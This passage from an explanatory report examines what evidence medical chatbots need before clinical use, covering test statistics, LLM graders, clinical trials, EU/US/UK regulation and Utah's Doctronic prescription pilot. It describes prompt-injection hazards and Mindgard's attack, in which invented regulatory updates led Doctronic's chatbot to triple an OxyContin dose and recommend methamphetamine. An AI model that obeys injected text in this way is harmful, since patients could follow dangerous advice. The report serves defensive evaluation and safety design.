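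These percentages are not directly comparable with the audit's, because here an answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write. Only one doctor judged each question, so some ratings may reflect personal opinion. Still, a substantial minority of the answers were unsafe even though the questions were not leading. Some failures occurred because the chatbots did not ask for more information. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models ask for it more often, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

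There is some evidence of improvement. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers from four newer chatbots about a wrist cartilage injury. Eight answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none of the 44 met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 44 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and there is far less misinformation about wrist injuries than about cancer cures or food supplements.

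## What evidence is needed before clinical use

Before patients rely on a medical chatbot, its developer should be able to explain why it is safe enough and support that explanation with tests, even if the law does not require it. Safety engineers call this argument an assurance case. In it, the developer claims that the chatbot is safe enough for one stated use, then lists the hazards that could make the claim false, the control for each hazard, and the evidence that each control works.

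A claim that a chatbot is ready for clinical use has to say what it will be used for, because evidence for one use may not apply to another. A chatbot that reliably repeats a leaflet's storage instructions could still be dangerous to a patient who asks whether her chest pain is serious.

### An assurance case for the leaflet chatbot

A developer might claim that when adults ask about a medicine in the chatbot's collection, the answers agree with the current approved leaflet and include the leaflet's warnings. A short case for this claim might cover three hazards, using controls from the designs described earlier. This example is an illustration, and nobody has tested this combination of controls.

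| Hazard | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden contraindication: pasted text or a poor search keeps a warning out of the answer | Software copies the warning sections to the screen without passing them through the model | Automatic tests that the warnings appear for every medicine, with and without injected text, and a trial of whether patients read and understand them |
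| An outdated leaflet | Software compares each leaflet with the regulator's current version every day, and stops answering about a medicine if the check fails | Records of the daily checks, and a drill in which staff load an old leaflet and time how long the chatbot goes on using it |
| An injected recommendation: hidden text makes the chatbot recommend another medicine or dose | The model returns only passage numbers, and software displays text that a pharmacist has approved | A code review showing that nothing the model writes reaches the screen, and attacks by outside testers who know the design |

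Each control leaves some risk. Patients may ignore the warnings, and injected text can still change which passages they see. A daily version check would not have caught the mistakes in the approved loperamide leaflet, so the developer also needs someone to follow notices about defective medicines.

The case also fails if the developer overlooks a hazard. For example, some users of a leaflet chatbot will be thinking about an overdose, and none of these three controls would help them. A reviewer should therefore look for missing hazards before checking the evidence for the listed ones.

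### What 3,000 safe answers show

Suppose the developer tests the chatbot on 3,000 questions that represent what patients ask, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent questions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately

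*p* = 3 / *n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 questions, the true rate may still be about 0.1%. If patients ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a day, that is 100 harmful answers every day. The real number may be much lower, but the test cannot show this.

| Questions tested, none harmful | True rate could still be | Harmful answers per 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
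| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many questions. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work.

Finding even one harmful answer among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the developer fixes that answer, a fair second test needs new questions, because the chatbot has been adjusted to pass the original ones and they are no longer a fair sample.

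An average can also hide a serious problem with one medicine. If the 3,000 questions cover 1,000 medicines equally, each medicine gets three. Even if all three answers about a medicine are safe, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 63%. The chatbot could therefore have a low overall rate of harmful answers and still mislead most people who ask about a rarely used drug. The developer should ask many more questions about the most dangerous medicines and report those results separately.

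### Why the limit does not hold against an attacker

The rule of three assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the chatbot will receive later, but an attacker can choose which messages to send. Suppose one message in a million makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous drug. A test with 3,000 random messages has only a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

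He can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Real attempts are not independent, so their success rate can differ from what this formula predicts. In the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, success rose more slowly than predicted, but an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than predicted.

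A test of resistance to attack should therefore state how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the design, whether they could see the answers and what counted as success. If every attack fails, that still shows only that those attackers failed. In the assurance case above, the code review is therefore stronger evidence against injected recommendations.

### How well graders find harmful answers

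All these calculations assume that someone notices every harmful answer. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many developers use a second language model as the grader. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such graders can detect when an answer to a patient leaves out something important.

Three models graded 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health and 1,281 answers from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. Clinicians had already marked omissions in the 540 answers and rated their severity. The models' grading methods ranged from a three-point scale to a detailed checklist.

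The researchers measured each grader's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

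Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician's comment was that the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the model's comment was that it lacked a list of symptoms and conditions that should make her stop exercising. A developer who revised the answer using only the model's comments would have left out the warning about falling weights.

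The 24.6% figure is uncertain because another model, GPT-5 Mini, compared the reasons. It counted full agreement whenever the grader mentioned the clinician's concern, even among many unrelated complaints, so a stricter count would be lower. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying criteria that clinicians had written. The graders scored far better, between 0.85 and 0.93, when they used the same criteria as a checklist, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result because the reference verdicts were based on that checklist too.

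Human reviewers also miss many errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and GPT-5 checked the sections for factual errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then examined the sections where the human reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, plus a few other sections.

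An individual first reviewer caught about 20% of the errors that the experts or fact-checkers later confirmed. GPT-5 caught 71% of those the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed. These figures are biased towards GPT-5, because the sections it flagged made up much of the pool and errors that nobody flagged were not counted. New runs of the model caught a smaller share, but still far more than a single reviewer.

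The experts did not agree reliably either. Two experts independently examined 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 92 of them (81%). That sounds high, but 89% of their verdicts were "error", so two people choosing at random in that proportion would agree about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 ≈ 0.05.

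An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of these sections were included because someone had already disagreed about them, so experts would probably agree more often on ordinary answers.

The two studies suggest that models are better at finding false statements than omissions, though the studies used different models and data. A grader can check a false statement in the text, but must know what the answer should have contained to notice an omission. For a leaflet chatbot, pharmacists can list in advance the warnings each type of question requires, and ordinary software can check whether the answers include them.

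Missed errors weaken the rule of three. If graders spot a share *s* of harmful answers and find none in *n*, the limit becomes

*p* = 3 / (*s* × *n*).

If a reviewer spots 20% of the harmful answers in a 3,000-question test, the true rate could be 0.5%, or 500 harmful answers a day instead of 100. Reviewers may well be better at spotting dangerous advice than factual errors in general. A developer can estimate *s*, the share that reviewers spot, by planting known errors among the test answers and counting how many they find.

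Raters can agree much more closely than the experts did. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five raters who did not know which chatbot had written each answer reached good to excellent agreement on 265 answers about survival with lung cancer. But raters who agree can all overlook the same mistake.

### A Parkinson's chatbot in public use

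Even well-graded test questions are only a guess at what patients will ask. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) instead examined every conversation from the first 129 days of a public chatbot in Germany. The chatbot, jAImes, belongs to a patient foundation and retrieves its information from 221 selected documents, which makes it similar to the leaflet chatbot. It is instructed not to interpret symptoms as a diagnosis, give doses or recommend changes in treatment.

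A separate model graded all 2,035 conversations and rated 1,803 of them (88.6%) as good. It flagged 212 for human review, and 12 more were reviewed because of user complaints. Specialists confirmed critical problems in five of these.

Neurologists then reviewed a random sample of 100 conversations that the model had rated as good and found critical errors in four, all concerning medicines. The chatbot had inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, recommended amantadine for tremor although it is not a first choice, misstated how long a slow-release medicine lasts, and confused one medicine with another.

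The 4% rate of critical errors has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,803 conversations rated as good, that implies about 72 critical errors, with a range of about 29 to 177. The review of flagged conversations and complaints had found five problems, so most of the critical errors were probably in conversations that the automatic grader had approved. Only one neurologist read each sampled conversation, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

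Three of the five problems found through flags and complaints involved users with suicidal thoughts. In two, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but otherwise handled the crisis poorly. In the third, the chatbot gave no crisis contacts to a user recently diagnosed with Parkinson's, although it had instructions for such emergencies.

The foundation launched jAImes without a formal safety study. Clinicians had tested it informally for about six months, including by trying to provoke bad responses, but found none of these failures. The automatic grading took place only after the 129 days, so nobody was watching for emergencies while people used the chatbot. Lange and colleagues do not consider monitoring after launch a substitute for testing beforehand.

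The chatbot's developer and the foundation's president co-wrote the paper but did not judge any of the conversations. Because users were anonymous, the researchers could not find out whether anyone followed the wrong advice.

### Clinical studies with real patients

Measuring what happens to patients requires a prospective study, in which researchers recruit patients before they use the chatbot and follow them afterwards. Exam questions and simulated patients cannot replace such a study, because in the Oxford trial the results from neither predicted how well real people did.

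*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the diagnosis chatbot. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the conversation and a summary. Another doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it.

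The doctors never had to stop a chat, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such emergencies could still be as high as about 3%. The evidence for each model is weaker, because the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, and 50 conversations without a stop are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

A chat could also contain mistakes without being stopped. In the March 2026 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervising doctor clarified or corrected something on three occasions. For the version in *The Lancet*, TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one fabricated statement and five cases that needed clarification. Patients using AMIE alone would have had nobody to clarify or correct anything.

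Eight weeks later, researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the comparison relied on clinicians' judgement. Those clinicians may have read AMIE's suggestions first, which could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was.

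Doctors who did not know whether each diagnosis and treatment plan came from AMIE or a clinician rated the two sets as similar in overall quality, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, so it cannot show whether the chat improved anyone's health.

The study also excluded many of the patients who would need the most care. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and participants had to speak English and use a computer. Pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health could not take part. Two such patients got in because the reason recorded for their appointment differed from their real concern, and they had to leave during the chat. A public chatbot could not rely on patients to exclude themselves.

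In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China to use the chatbot PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. PreA took a patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist the patient was about to see.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists rated how much the reports helped coordinate care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it, but the reports in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex.

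Random assignment makes it likely that PreA caused these differences. But the trial's main results concern time and experience, and a shorter consultation is an improvement only if the doctor doesn't miss more. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. The doctor is supposed to catch the diagnosis chatbot's mistakes, but 15 seconds leaves little time to notice that a summary omits how a headache began.

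The largest of these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), studied patient outcomes in Kenya and tested a tool for clinicians, not patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, worked with or without a language model that commented on their notes. The researchers randomised the clinicians instead of the patients because a clinician could not realistically switch the tool's influence on and off between patients.

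Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool may therefore have reduced the odds of failure by up to 45% or increased them by up to 8%.

Deaths and hospital admissions affected 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other, too few to compare reliably. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harm.

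An earlier study in the same network of clinics shows why studies should measure patients' outcomes. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over 39,849 visits. The later randomised trial found better notes and treatment plans, but no clear improvement in patients' health. Many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician writes, so reducing errors may change few outcomes.

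The trial also casts doubt on human oversight as a safeguard. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians rejected the advice in 232 cases and followed only part of it in 573. The experts considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

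None of these studies compares a leaflet chatbot with the paper leaflet. A trial could give one group the leaflet and another the leaflet and the chatbot, then ask both what they would do in realistic situations, such as after missing a dose or before taking a second painkiller. If 80% of people chose correctly with the leaflet alone, about 900 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 85%. This trial would be far more feasible than one that waited for rare injuries, but it would measure decisions rather than harm. It would also need to include some people with contraindications, because warnings matter most to them.

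### Access, logs and incidents

Testing a chatbot before launch doesn't protect it if somebody can later change its leaflets. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out a security checklist that covers preparation and use, and assign each task to developers, hospital security staff, managers or clinicians. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the checklist in real health systems.

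The recommendation before launch is to check where the model came from and who has modified it, because a model downloaded from a public collection may contain a backdoor that ordinary tests miss and further safety training does not remove. After launch, the recommendations are to verify users' identities, limit how many requests each user can make and keep users' conversations separate.

A public leaflet chatbot may work better without a login, because people ask more freely about embarrassing problems when they are anonymous. Request limits slow down an attacker but do not stop one who uses several devices. It is more important to restrict who can change the leaflets, the developer's instructions and the fixed warnings, and at least two people should approve each change.

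Goh and colleagues also recommend logging the system's activity, including blocked requests, and setting up alerts for suspicious use. A leaflet chatbot's log should include the versions of the model and the leaflet, the passages shown and the warnings displayed, so that the developer can trace a wrong answer. Without the leaflet version, the developer could not tell whether the model had misstated the text or the text was out of date.

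Logs of health questions are sensitive, but if they leave out names, operators may be unable to contact a user who received a bad answer. Because jAImes does not identify its users, its operators could not contact the person whose suicidal thoughts it had mishandled. They considered identifying users but decided against it, partly because anonymity makes people more willing to disclose such thoughts. A leaflet chatbot could let patients leave an address for safety notices.

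The checklist calls for a plan for handling incidents without spelling out its steps. Suppose a pharmacist finds that the chatbot has used an outdated leaflet for nine days. A workable plan might be:

1. Stop the chatbot from answering questions about that medicine and show a link to the current leaflet.
2. Save the logs and find every answer that used the old text.
3. Have a pharmacist decide which of those answers could have harmed someone.
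4. Contact the affected patients if possible, and otherwise publish a notice on the chatbot's first page.
5. Report the incident to the company and, where appropriate, the regulator.
6. Find out why the daily version check failed, fix it and add the case to the regular tests.

The plan should name the person who can switch the chatbot off, including at night and at weekends. Hospitals usually have security staff and committees for such decisions, but a small company that offers a chatbot directly to patients may not.

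### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version tested. After the evaluation of jAImes, its developer replaced the model that wrote answers from the documents and the software that helped find relevant passages, so the 4% figure does not describe the current chatbot. Lange and colleagues repeated the conversation in which the chatbot had offered a suicidal user no help, and it now responds as intended, but this does not show that it handles other crises correctly.

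How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Passage selection, summaries, refusals and resistance to attack may all differ | The full set of questions and attacks |
| A new leaflet | Old advice may survive in stored summaries or translations | Every type of question about that medicine, and whether any old text remains |
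| New instructions or search settings | The chatbot may miss passages or refuse questions that it used to answer | The full set of questions and the attacks |
| A newly published attack | A control may fail against it | That attack and variations on it |
| A new feature, such as web search | It may introduce hazards that the assurance case does not cover | The whole assurance case, starting with the list of hazards |

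The developer should run the same questions on the old and new models, which makes it easy to spot answers that were safe before and are now harmful. Each new model also needs questions that nobody has used to improve the chatbot, and its count of safe answers starts from zero. If 3,000 safe answers came from the old model and 300 from the new one, the upper limit on the new model's rate of harmful answers is 1%.

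A developer that uses a model hosted by a supplier may not control when the model changes. The developer should use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and find out how long that version will remain available. If the supplier withdraws it at short notice, the developer may have to choose between launching an untested replacement and switching the chatbot off. For a leaflet chatbot, it is safer to show the approved leaflet without a model until the replacement has been tested.

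## Who sets the conditions: regulators and the Utah pilot

Whether the law requires any of this testing depends mainly on whether the chatbot is a medical device, though a careful developer might do all of it voluntarily.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software is a medical device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The intended purpose is what the developer says the product is for in its instructions, advertising and any disclaimer. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis therefore matters legally, but a disclaimer carries little weight if the company's other claims contradict it.

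US medical device law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The main condition, explained in the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely on the software. A chatbot that advises patients cannot use this exemption. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk software, including programs that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise patients when to see a doctor.

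In the *Snitem* case (2017), decided under the earlier EU device directive, the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it checks a patient's own data for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The current EU regulation, 2017/745, does not cover software that only stores, transmits or searches for information. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software can be in class III, the highest.

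In Great Britain, MHRA guidance makes a similar distinction between reference information and software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's details. The British rules still derive from older EU directives, which put much medical software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

The table applies these rules to the example systems. No regulator has ruled on them, so the entries are inferences.

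| What the chatbot does | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows passages from a leaflet | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Checks a leaflet against the patient's illnesses and medicines | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | Probably a device |
| Gives the patient a diagnosis from a database | A device, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules | A device, class IIa or higher | A device |

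Even when a doctor makes the diagnosis and the diagnosis chatbot is closer to a messaging service, it would probably still be a medical device, because its summary determines what the doctor learns about the patient.

These rules give the developer of a leaflet chatbot an incentive to leave patients to apply general warnings themselves, even though many need help with that step. A chatbot that asks a patient about her kidneys and warns her that a medicine is unsafe for her would probably be a medical device, while one that only shows her the general warning probably would not.

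### Do the rules require tests against attacks?

Lee and colleagues argue that US and European rules lack requirements on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks. To assess this claim, it helps to distinguish a general duty to make a system robust from a requirement to run a particular test.

The EU's AI Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't named but fits the description. The article also requires systems to cope as well as possible with errors that arise when people use them, which could cover a patient's honest mistake.

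Medical devices do not have to meet this duty yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A device on sale by the later date has to comply only if its design then changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly.

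In the US, developers of internet-connected medical devices must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, including a way for outsiders to report them. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and reporting how independent the testers were. The guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignores it may struggle to get a device authorised.

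| Rule | General duty | Required test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist outsiders' attempts to change the output | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Identify and manage risks | Tests against thresholds the developer sets in advance |
| US device law and FDA guidance | Give reasonable assurance that the device is secure | Penetration tests recommended, with no set of injection attacks |
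| British device regulations | Validate software according to the state of the art | None specified |

The claim is therefore too broad if it means the rules ignore robustness, but it is largely right about testing. None of these rules specifies which injection attacks developers should try, how many attempts to allow or what success rate is acceptable. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that duty falls on the companies that build the models and concerns large-scale risks, so a model could pass those tests and still recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman.

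Regulators have a reason not to specify the attacks, because developers would train their systems to pass a fixed list while attackers moved on to other methods. Regulators could instead require outside testers to choose the attacks and publish how many they tried.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah set its own conditions for one medical AI system through a contract with Doctronic, a New York company that runs a telehealth clinic and a free public chatbot for health questions. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules while Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for patients with chronic illnesses.

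The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, Doctronic and two state agencies signed it in October 2025. The service started in December at $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026.

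The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed the medicine and it is on a list of about 190. It may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
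2. The software matches the name and medicine, then checks the prescription in Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

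The second step is a strong defence against injected text because the patient cannot edit the record. The third step is weaker because much of the information comes only from the patient. If a patient who takes a blood thinner forgets to mention the ibuprofen she bought without a prescription, the software may renew a medicine that a doctor would have wanted to discuss.

Before the questions begin, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing and can ask for a doctor at any time. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The required disclosures do not include how often doctors disagree with the software.

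Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

With about 190 medicines on the list, 250 patients averages only 1.3 per medicine. The state later tightened this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines can now move to phase 2 only after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move.

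Random checks in phase 3 would often miss a rare mistake. If the software wrongly renewed a medicine for three patients in a month and doctors checked 10% of renewals at random, the chance that they would see none of the three is

0.9³ ≈ 73%.

Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation, but such graders are poor at noticing omissions.

### The attack on the public chatbot

In January 2026, the British security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported the results in March. By presenting invented regulatory updates as real, the researchers got the chatbot to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines. Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses, so it benefits from publicity about them, but Doctronic did not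 dispute that the attack worked.

Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle replied that the generated text "doesn't authorize a prescription", according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. He said the manipulation affected only one session and that the Utah system is built differently. It takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and cannot prescribe anything that isn't on the list.

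If that description is accurate, the most alarming finding, that the chatbot agreed to triple an opioid dose, could not lead to the drug being supplied, because separate software rejects every opioid. Mindgard's test can neither confirm nor refute this reply, which depends on the system's design. Mindgard's founder said the company could not prove or disprove that another version existed.

Pavelle's reply also leaves open whether manipulated text could mislead a doctor. Axios reports that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session, but it does not report that any clinician received an altered summary. Pavelle said that controlled substances remain excluded whatever a generated note contains. That exclusion covers OxyContin, but it would not protect a patient taking a blood thinner on the refill list if the summary omitted a bleeding ulcer.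 In phase 1, the reviewing doctor might catch the omission by questioning the patient, but would have little reason to ask if the summary looked complete.

The attack is more worrying for users of the public chatbot. Doctronic told the state that it serves tens of thousands of people a day, and its agreement with Utah excludes its other services. Someone who pastes in a convincing but false medical announcement has none of the protections that Pavelle described.

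Mindgard says it reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying it was resolved. The researchers wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the request again. The agreement's cybersecurity terms focus on data leaks and software integrity, and do not require adversarial testing or a process for handling such reports. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic continually runs adversarial tests.

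About three months after the launch, the state acknowledged the findings in an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

### The medical board's objection

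On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already in use. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions, and judge whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

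The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. It says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal.

That was a good answer for phase 1, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases, when the medicine can reach the patient before any doctor has looked at the case. The state could have kept phase 1 running and promised not to start phase 2 without the board's agreement. Instead, it offered to share data and discuss progress with the board, but kept that decision for itself.

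### Should the software see the patient's full record?

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received. A full health record may also contain the patient's kidney tests, blood pressure, allergies and recent hospital stays. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain these records. It recommended that the software encourage patients to share their record or speak to a doctor by video, and ask for a reason if they decline both.

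The office mainly argues that people often get renewals without anyone consulting their full record. Utah pharmacists can supply some medicines in an emergency using only the pharmacy's own records, and busy clinics may approve requests with little review. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

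The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may know her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic's software also renews long-term treatment, for which past test results are most useful.

The office's second argument, that the list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, is less convincing. The memorandum itself gives metformin, statins and a common type of antidepressant as examples of medicines for which a record could reveal a problem, and all three are on the list. The memorandum also recommends laboratory tests for patients who take certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, which are on the list too.

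The office proposed that the software ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before every renewal, and that these patients see a doctor after about 90 days. It also proposed removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat. These measures would reduce the danger from missing records.

The memorandum also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals under the pilot. The agreement had never waived patients' right to sue, but a patient who read the terms might have assumed otherwise.

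### The first five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply:

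| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 193 | 87 (found the referral too cautious) |

The 65 cases matter most for safety. In phase 1, the doctor can ask for the missing information before the patient gets the medicine. In phase 2, the software could send renewals like these to the pharmacy before a doctor sees them. If the rate stayed the same, about 1 request in 15 would lead to a renewal that a doctor would have delayed.

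Many of those renewals may have been harmless. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the disagreements generally carried mild risk and that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the software's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion.

But the doctors judged each renewal using the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot didn't ask about something important and the patient didn't mention it, both the chatbot and the doctor could approve an unsafe renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The doctors also work for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could address both problems by having outside doctors interview a sample of patients.

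The results do not show whether the pilot achieves its main purpose, which is to help patients take their medicines more reliably. In its early update, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of the measurements of benefits for later phases.

### The FDA's absence

In January, the FDA took no position on the pilot and said the issue was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. A Russian summary of that report, The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, adds that the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

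Utah's agreement waives only state rules, so the FDA could still decide that the software is a medical device. The exemption for software that advises professionals might cover phase 1, when a doctor reviews each recommendation before acting. It would be a poor fit for phases 2 and 3, because the software can then send a renewal to the pharmacy before a doctor reviews it. Both points about the exemption are inferences from the FDA's guidance. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's summary, says only that device requirements may apply, depending on a tool's intended use and functions.

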